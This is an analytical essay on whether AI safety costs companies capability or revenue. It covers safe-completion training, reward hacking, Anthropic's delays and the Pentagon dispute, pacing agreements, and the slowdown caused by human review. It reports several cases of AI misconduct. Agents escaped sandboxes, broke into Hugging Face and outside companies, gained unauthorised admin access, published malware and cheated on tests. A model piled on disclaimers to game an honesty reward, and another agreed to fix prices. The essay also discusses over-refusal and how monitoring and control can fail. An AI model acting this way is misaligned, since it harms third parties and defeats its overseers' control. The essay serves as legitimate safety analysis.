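*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 post, argues that the alignment tax can fall below zero, which most accounts treat as the best possible value. In that case, the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable. The post's main example is the kind of training that produced InstructGPT. Every leading AI company has adopted this training, including some that seem to care little about alignment, and the post takes this as a sign that they need it to compete. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which reported that such training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion weights somewhat less capable.

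The post also gives the example of rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer, and says this made OpenAI's o1 models both safer and more capable. A more speculative example is an AI that weighs other people's interests as part of its own goals. Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, suggested in the discussion of the post that many social skills may depend on such a design.

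An alignment windfall is an investment that a company expects to help with alignment and raise its profits within a year. Suppose a company sells a research assistant to scientists, who stake their reputations on its answers. If the assistant breaks each question into small steps that a scientist can check, customers get more reliable answers and the operators can see how the AI reached its conclusions. The company has no reason to remove these steps, because customers pay for them. Tools for looking inside a model could be another windfall, since a developer can use them to find ordinary faults as well as signs of deception.

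The dispute over negative taxes is largely about which model to use as the baseline. Suppose a raw model scores 50 for usefulness, a model trained only to be helpful scores 90, and a model trained to be both helpful and harmless scores 88. The harmless model is 38 points better than the raw model but 2 points worse than the helpful-only model, which is the one a careless competitor would sell. A commenter on the post objected that raters who rewarded only helpfulness would probably produce a more capable model. The reply was that human feedback does far more than make a model refuse things. That is true, but it supports the training as a whole, not the harmlessness training that a competitor would leave out.

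Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the easiest dangerous superhuman AI remained easier to build than the easiest safe one. The reply accepted this. A company also gives up capability when it spends money on alignment that would have bought more capability elsewhere. The post says that trade-offs would remain, and claims only that some techniques improve both safety and usefulness.

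### A better alternative to refusing

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI tested one such technique in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The paper first describes a weakness of models trained either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance, but flatly refused when the researchers asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. The full answer could have helped somebody build a bomb, and the refusal was useless to a fireworks professional.

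Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the model's answer rather than the user's likely intent. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A complete but dangerous answer might score *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0, and a bare refusal *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. General advice that points to the relevant safety standards might score *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the training favours it over the other two.

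The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of the training. Outside reviewers then compared the versions' answers to 2,000 requests to ChatGPT, many of them harmless, on topics related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old version, which was trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the old one in 30%, and the rest were ties. The new version also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. However, an automatic grader found slightly more violations from the new version when users with obvious bad intent asked about illegal activity, though these seemed less serious.

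OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, and similar research has continued. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the refusal but steers the model to add an explanation and a constructive alternative. Yuan and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that the older safety training made models less useful than it had to. But it compared two ways of guarding against misuse and didn't compare either with an unguarded model. A customer who wants the forbidden details will still get more from an unguarded model.

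One result for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks, is less encouraging. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports training several models on pairs of better and worse behaviour. Models that gained more in helpfulness tended to lose more in safety, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. None of the trained models became both safe and helpful, even when the researchers trained for both at once. But the training data included behaviour by GPT-5.1 that was both safe and helpful, so the combination is possible, and the trade-off may come from the training method or from too little data.

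### Reward hacking

Agents learn mostly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, and the program can score them wrongly. Reward hacking is exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended. In an early example from OpenAI, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting the same targets and never finished the race. If the battery company rewarded its AI for the lifetimes recorded in its test database, the AI could raise its score by editing the database. The company's batteries would be no better, and it would have an AI that tampers with records.

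Removing reward hacking therefore makes an agent both safer and more useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers, which raised its score but made the answers worse. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February 2026 to get rid of this and similar habits. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system behind them. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty, including some that a model could cheat on and some that it could not complete.

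Anthropic also tested what happens without this work. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks they knew a model could cheat on. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies to steal an answer key. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader rewarded that. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. These were simulations, and the researchers chose faulty tasks on purpose, so the experiment shows what reward hacking can cause, but not how often ordinary training causes it.

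Fixing the tasks delayed Anthropic's training, but it was also meant to keep the model from learning to cheat. A competitor that skipped the repairs would finish sooner and might get higher scores, though cheating would inflate some of them.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the tests without some of its product safeguards, relying on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on their tasks got online anyway and shared their discoveries on an improvised message board. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions, and they ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data. They also gained administrator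 access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They had read about a check on how they got each answer, but OpenAI's version of the test lacked it, so the extra work never improved their scores. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent that stopped and reported such a task as impossible would have been safer and cheaper to run.

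The incident disrupted OpenAI's work and cost it money. The agents' activity had already knocked out an internal software service on 4 July, before the break-in. Afterwards the company locked away the model mainly responsible and moved staff to security work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, restarted on 28 August. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the investigation's computing alone.

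Weak control caused only part of this. OpenAI also had signs that Astra, an upcoming model that took no part in the attack, might be dangerously good at hacking, and it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a more direct link, saying the breach forced the company to pause training.

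OpenAI already had measures that would have helped. When it later tested the model with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff over a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it had improved that system with hindsight. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it watches, compared with under 1% for Anthropic's latest filters against misuse. The incident is a good argument for spending that much computing on monitoring, but it also shows that controlling a capable agent can take substantial extra computing whenever the agent runs.

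OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and the company later found a fourth incident. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

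In its September assessment, Anthropic attributed these incidents partly to the models' recklessness and partly to their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It also searched about 481 million records of model activity for similar cases. Anthropic has not said how much these measures cost.

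### The business case for control

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", so they would expect companies to learn from such losses. They use "control" to mean measures such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what an AI can access. It does not require a person to approve every action, which they think would remove most of the benefit of automation.

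Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has been cautious, leads the industry. Uber, whose self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety, had to sell it, and Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. They think safety helped to cause these results. But the comparison covers only a few companies, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence. The case shows only that carelessness can hurt a business when everybody can see a crash, trace it to the car and punish the company.

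But many failures are harder to see or harm someone other than the customer, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede. They point out that mines, steamboats and meatpackers competed by cutting safety, because buyers could not judge it and companies could leave others to bear the damage. Their example from AI is social media, where it is hard to prove that a recommendation system caused a particular harm, and competition has pushed companies towards stronger recommendations. They want regulation to address such cases. They also acknowledge that an AI that escaped and copied itself could cause a catastrophe that a company's later bankruptcy would not undo.

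Their optimism also depends on AI not becoming meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their doubts about superintelligence and their view that control is enough without alignment. No experiment can yet settle that disagreement, and the incidents of 2026 involved systems that people could still find and shut down.

The reaction to those incidents also suggests that the commercial benefits of control do not fully cover its costs. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system to slow AI development. Axios reports that the signatories acknowledged that no company could afford to slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some models but that neither was stopping. If slowing down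 had been profitable, the companies would not have needed their competitors to join in.

### Where safety and usefulness part

Making an AI safer most reliably makes it more useful when the person using it sees the failure and is harmed by it. A scientist who catches an assistant inventing a reference will switch to a better assistant. InstructGPT did well because the people who received the bad answers were also the ones choosing between models.

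Making an AI safer can stop being useful to the company that pays for it when the damage would fall on others. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems, but also into those of Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests. Suppose monitoring would cost the battery company $2 million a year and would remove a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its AI does $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million a year, far more than the monitoring costs, so society would benefit from it. But if the company is worth $500 million, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year and it saves money on average by skipping the monitoring.

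Companies also learn the wrong lesson when failures are rare. At those odds, 99% of companies that went without monitoring for ten years would have no accident. Each would be $20 million better off than a competitor that paid for monitoring, and investors comparing the two would see only the saving.

Hidden failures give no warning. The fourth Claude incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company didn't find it until August. An OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the company did not connect its models to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The model that Qi and colleagues trained to cheat looked aligned in tests with no obvious grader, so a customer might have been happy with it. A superintelligent AI that was good at hiding sabotage would look even more useful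 until it acted. This last claim is an argument rather than a finding, but it describes the case in which market pressure would help least.

Finally, some limits forbid profitable actions. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices with competitors, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. An AI that refuses to fix prices earns its owner less than one that agrees to, at least until the authorities detect the scheme. Better training can make the refusal more reliable or more polite, but it cannot recover the lost profit. Nor can it recover profit lost to milder limits that customers dislike. Leike notes that the image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors, which were more widely adopted, though they differed in other ways too.

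## What has restraint cost AI companies so far?

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, admitted people slowly from a waiting list and blocked violent, sexual and political images. In August, the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, run at home and modify. OpenAI dropped its waiting list the following month, but Leike noted that its competitors were more widely adopted.

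OpenAI's safeguards may have driven some users away, but Stable Diffusion was also free, and programmers could build on it. Midjourney, another popular competitor, did well even though it had filters and charged its regular users. Nobody can tell from this episode how many users OpenAI lost because of its safeguards.

The record from 2026 is more detailed. Most of it concerns Anthropic, which has said more than its competitors about what it has given up by being cautious. It wants a reputation for caution, so it has a reason to describe its sacrifices as large. Also, most of its limits guard against people misusing the AI and don't make the AI easier to correct or stop.

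### The Mythos delay

Anthropic had the first of its Mythos-class models in February 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Claude Mythos Preview the first AI that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into it. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave it only to selected partners who defend important software. It did not make Mythos-class models generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

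*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on what the company lost through restraint: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Amodei said this in October in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill.

A competitor came close within months. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, presented GLM-5.3 in August, and by mid-September the model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that it was also good at building complete exploits without help. By mid-September, about seven months had passed since February, and Anthropic's models had been on general sale for only the last three. On this one ability, the delay used up more than half of Anthropic's head start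 over GLM-5.3.

That probably overstates the loss. Anthropic would have needed some time to prepare the models for sale even without new safeguards. Z.ai also held its model back for a while. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

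The US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models on 12 June, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, describes a two-week halt under an export restriction, followed by limited permission to release Mythos 5. Any estimate of what Anthropic lost that summer therefore includes the effects of both its own caution and the government's order.

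The delay did not visibly reduce Anthropic's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) puts revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue thus more than doubled in the second quarter, when Anthropic was mostly withholding its best model, and grew more slowly in the third, once the model was on sale. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to data-retention issues with one model, unpopular versions of another and a strong new model from OpenAI. Revenue might have grown faster without the delay, but Anthropic admits it had underestimated how much computing it would need, so it may have been unable to serve many more customers.

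The delay mainly benefited people outside Anthropic. Anthropic's partners used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. Access was limited, but TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's account to reach the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

GLM-5.3 is a less restricted product than Claude. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model succeeded at attacks with several stages but broke its users' instructions in separate evaluations. The weak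 safeguards help users who want to attack somebody else's computers, but nobody who wants an assistant to stay within set bounds gains from an AI that ignores them.

### Turning customers away

In October, Amodei listed nine decisions, including Mythos, that he said had cost Anthropic money while making AI safer. Another concerns the company's filters against biological weapons, which are strict enough that biologists joke about them. Amodei said that competitors sometimes use this against Anthropic when selling to the same customers. The company's latest classifiers add very little computing, but that doesn't help a customer whose harmless question about a virus goes unanswered. Amodei also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

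This is a competitive disadvantage that a rival's salesman can quickly demonstrate. Amodei gave no figure for the lost sales. They are probably concentrated among biologists and drug companies, who ask questions that look dangerous, and a developer can win some of these customers back by checking who they are. Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms: Fable, with strong safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos, for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. For customers who qualify, the disadvantage is then partly the paperwork and the wait for approval.

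Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese control, and Amodei counted the company's support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, among its costly decisions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he went further and asked for the government to have the power to block the release of models that outside testers find too dangerous. Such a law would bind Anthropic's competitors too, so the harm to Anthropic comes mainly from politicians and companies that dislike the proposal.

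### The Pentagon dispute

The US military punished Anthropic for limiting military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a threat to national security, and OpenAI took the contract.

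Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with conflicting results. In August a federal court in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

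The worst risks to Anthropic here come from the customer's political power, which most buyers of AI don't have. An ordinary customer who dislikes a product's limits buys another product, but this one also told every other part of the government to stop buying, and the designation could frighten private companies that do business with the military. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

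Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the order, so the dispute didn't stop the company from growing. But military customers would matter much more in a contest between states than they do in this year's market, so a developer that supplies no weapons could lead in sales and still have little influence over a war.

According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer has more control over its AI if it can correct and restrict it after delivery, but customers may see this as a reason to buy from somebody else. A general would want to be certain that the supplier couldn't change the system during a battle. That objection would disappear if the military held the controls itself, so it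 applies to the supplier's control and not to human control in general.

### What Anthropic tells investors

In October, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file before it can sell shares to the American public. It includes more than 90 pages of risks to the business. The most direct statements that safety could put Anthropic at a disadvantage concern politics. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks its public positions could lead to investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and enforcement that similar competitors would not face. Anthropic still expects to keep taking such positions.

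The prospectus also describes pressure against restraint. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that Anthropic's success depends largely on building the best models, which may improve faster than the company can develop safety measures for them. According to Mowshowitz, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If that is right, a company that slows this process for safety puts its whole business at risk.

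Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they list almost anything that might go wrong. Anthropic also warns in the filing that a harmful incident could drive customers away and cost more than insurers can cover. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic takes both dangers seriously, but it shows little about how large either one is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much the company would give up for safety, which would make sense in a document meant to attract investors.

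### Where the careful company stands

Even so, Anthropic is not losing. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2, the version with strong safeguards against hacking and biological weapons, first on its index of AI models. Anthropic had given up part of its lead that spring and was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

Anthropic ranks high, but it might be further ahead without its safeguards. Its rank is still evidence against the claim that any serious restraint puts a company out of contention. Talented staff, money and good research have so far made up for whatever Anthropic has given up.

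In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to hire joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. This is his own impression, but a company that depends on a few hundred rare specialists could plausibly gain more from hiring them than it loses because of its filters.

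Less restricted products are also winning customers, though apparently for other reasons. A November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, which the news site The Record covered, found that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash are adopting Chinese open-weight models. It attributes this to the models' low prices, ease of customisation and good performance.

The price advantage has little to do with control. A company that can get a good enough AI for a tenth of the price would presumably choose it whether or not it refused to discuss viruses. Ease of customisation is harder to separate from control. A customer who has downloaded a model can train it on company documents, but can also train away its refusals, and the developer cannot monitor the copy or switch it off. Some of what buyers call flexibility is therefore the absence of the developer's control, although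 customers still control their copies, as the battery company would control an AI that ran on its own computers.

### Slowing the research itself

A developer that withholds a model from customers gives up revenue but perhaps very little capability, because it can still use the model for research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it, but was not slowing development broadly.

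On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, which a thief could copy. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

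This limit has more to do with control than the others described so far. Better alignment should make the model less likely to work against its operators, and operators cannot inspect or stop a stolen copy. In Leike's terms, the six-week delay is a time-to-deployment tax.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, six weeks would be nearly half of that lead. It would be an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese company.

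Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic is giving up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, and that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by a similar amount. If so, the gap between the two companies may be about what it would have been had neither slowed down. The financial firm Wedbush expects Amodei's letter to have no material near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs, according to a headline summary on the same site as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

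Anthropic also set itself a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring longer waits, of 60 to 90 days. The waits are meant to give people time to find out whether a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

How much research time a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model would have helped. If the new model would make capability research 20% faster than the old model does, a 14-day wait loses the equivalent of 2.8 days of work at the old pace, and a 90-day wait loses 18. If the new model would triple the speed of research, the same waits lose 28 and 180 days of work. The 14-day rule sets a company back little if its models improve gradually, but would set it back much more when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

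### Shared and unilateral delays

A company that delays loses much less of its lead if its competitors delay too. Suppose company A is eight weeks ahead of B, a domestic competitor, and 35 weeks ahead of C, a foreign one. The table shows how A's lead changes depending on which companies postpone their next models by six weeks.

| Who delays | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 weeks | 35 weeks |
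| A alone | 2 weeks | 29 weeks |
| A and B | 8 weeks | 29 weeks |
| All three | 8 weeks | 35 weeks |

If all three delay, A may still earn less because it has to sell its old model for six more weeks. But its customers have no better model to switch to, and A can use its idle computers to serve them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose an agreement that would slow AI in this way. In their example, a company without an agreement uses 66% of its computing to make AI more capable. Under the agreement, it uses 20% for this and 51% to serve customers.

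B, however, gains six weeks on A if A delays alone, and gives up that gain if it delays too. So B has a reason to praise A's restraint and carry on, or to promise a delay and cheat. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies record what each of their computers is doing, in a form outsiders could audit, though no group of companies has tried this. They think the basic version would be too easy to fool, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

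This also explains why companies that ask for a general slowdown may refuse to stop alone. Fortune (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the summer's temporary slowdowns but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of separate decisions by each company. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin considers how the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In June Anthropic had said it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, and Mowshowitz took its October prospectus to mean that it wouldn't slow down alone. Five weeks later Anthropic announced that it had slowed down alone. The six-week delay is far short of a pause, but it shows that a company can sometimes sustain more restraint than its published conditions require.

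### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Competition has also changed AI companies' own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could no longer keep its models safe. The third version, from February 2026, dropped this commitment. TechTrenches describes its replacement as a set of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

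The new policy does allow a pause, but only if Anthropic is leading the field and there is a material risk of catastrophe, according to a summary in the newsletter Memorandum. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that the old promise had become untenable because if Anthropic stopped while less careful developers carried on, the world would be no safer and somebody else would lead the race.

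The first of these conditions limits how much Anthropic can lose. A company with a two-month lead can delay for two months before it falls behind and the condition no longer holds. Anthropic has in effect offered to use its lead for safety, but not to give up its place near the front. Under such a rule, a company that never leads would not have to pause, however dangerous its models were.

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a related clause since April 2025. It allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. GLM-5.3, which has weak defences against hackers, looks like the kind of release the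 clause is meant to cover.

Such clauses are reasonable for misuse. If anybody can download an AI that writes exploits, a second company that blocks the same requests loses customers and prevents little additional harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to control. If one company's AI has escaped from its operators, a second escaped AI would add to the danger, so the second company's precautions are as useful as before. A clause that lets a company relax its monitoring of its own AI because a competitor has done so would need another justification, such as keeping up with that competitor.

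These revisions are the best evidence that developers believe restraint puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Kaplan gave competition as a reason for changing the policy, even though admitting it was bound to bring criticism. The revisions don't show that the old promise would have made Anthropic lose its position, because the company never had to keep it.

### Must the careful company lead?

Anthropic's strategy assumes that a careful developer can stay at the front. Lawfare quotes the company calling this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei calls the intended result a race to the top, in which competitors copy good practices because employees, customers and the public reward them. He says this works better for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead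 also accelerates the field".

If Anthropic builds a better model to gain more influence over safety, OpenAI has to work faster to catch up, which leaves Anthropic less time for precautions. Each company can honestly believe that the others are making it hurry. The belief that a careful company must lead therefore helps create the competition that puts careful companies at such a disadvantage.

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, made a related criticism in an open letter to former colleagues. Zarkesh warned that the company's continued work at the frontier, together with an overly adversarial attitude to its competitors, could in some circumstances make the whole field less safe. Zarkesh also questioned whether the race to the top can work without trust, communication and shared standards, and wrote that leading by example is hard "when you have alienated the people you are trying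 to influence". But Zarkesh credited Anthropic with valuable safety research and with attracting altruistic people, and came to think that an earlier opinion of OpenAI's chief executive had been too cynical.

Neither side has measured the effect it describes. Measuring it would require knowing how fast OpenAI and Z.ai would have moved if Anthropic had stayed a few months behind or had never existed. Z.ai's behaviour partly fits both accounts. It worked quickly to match Mythos, but it also delayed its open release for safety and added filters, monitoring and training against malicious requests. Anthropic had hoped others would copy precautions like these, although Z.ai's versions didn't work very well in Anthropic's tests.

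## How much speed is lost when humans check what an AI does?

The delays that AI companies have accepted so far lasted weeks and applied to one model at a time. Human checking adds a shorter delay every time an AI finishes a piece of work. This delay hardly matters while the AI works at roughly its reviewer's speed, but an AI that is a thousand times faster spends most of its time waiting for review.

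### The arithmetic of waiting

As one part of a process gets faster, the parts that stay slow take up a larger share of the total time. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a human check takes up half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed.

Suppose a project would take a person *w* hours, an AI does the same work *s* times faster, and a human needs *r* hours to review the result. Without the review the project takes *w*/*s* hours, and with it *w*/*s* + *r*. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the slowdown:

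slowdown = 1 + (*r* × *s*) / *w*

The table applies this to a battery project that needs 100 hours of work and 2 hours of review.

| Speed of the AI | Time without review | Time with review | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 100 hours | 102 hours | 1.02 |
| 50 times faster | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 |
| 1,000 times faster | 6 minutes | 2 hours 6 minutes | 21 |

The reviewed project takes at least two hours, however fast the AI becomes. A company that requires the review can therefore work at most 50 times as fast as an unchecked human researcher.

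Finished work also waits while reviewers are not at work. If a manager works eight hours a day and the AI finishes at a random moment, the file waits over five hours on average before the manager opens it. At fifty-fold speed, adding that wait to the review time raises the slowdown from 2 to about 4.7.

A company can avoid some of the delay by hiring more reviewers. If an AI finishes a project every six minutes and each review takes one person two hours, the company needs twenty reviewers on duty. Each result still arrives two hours late, but the company completes as many projects as an unchecked rival, and the cost is mostly wages. This doesn't work when each project depends on the one before, as it often does in research, because the AI can't start the next experiment until somebody has approved the last.

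The table also leaves out delays that the careless rival faces too. Suppose 40 of the 100 hours are laboratory tests that no software can speed up. With a thousandfold speed-up on the other 60 hours, the project takes about 40 hours without review and 42 with it, a slowdown of only 5%. Human review slows a project most where everything else happens inside a computer, as in trading, hacking and some AI research.

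Finally, the formula treats review time as fixed. Better summaries and tools could shorten it, or it could grow as the work gets harder to follow. It can also shrink because tired or trusting reviewers stop reading properly. The company then regains its speed by giving up most of the control the review was meant to provide.

### Advisers and agents

One old proposal for keeping people in charge is to build AI systems that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, called such a system a tool AI and gave Google Maps as an example. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent AI does the same calculation and then acts on the result itself.

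The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools, partly for economic reasons. In high-frequency trading, for example, if a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the speed, and a firm with an overseer will lose trades to firms without one. The faster the AI gets, the more its owner gains by replacing the human, even with an AI that is worse in other respects. Customers also want results more than advice, so they would rather be taken to their destination than given good directions to it.

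Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next will learn more from the same resources than one that is simply given its data. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can't do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave like a tool whenever acting wouldn't help. The proof concerns performance, not safety, and assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back.

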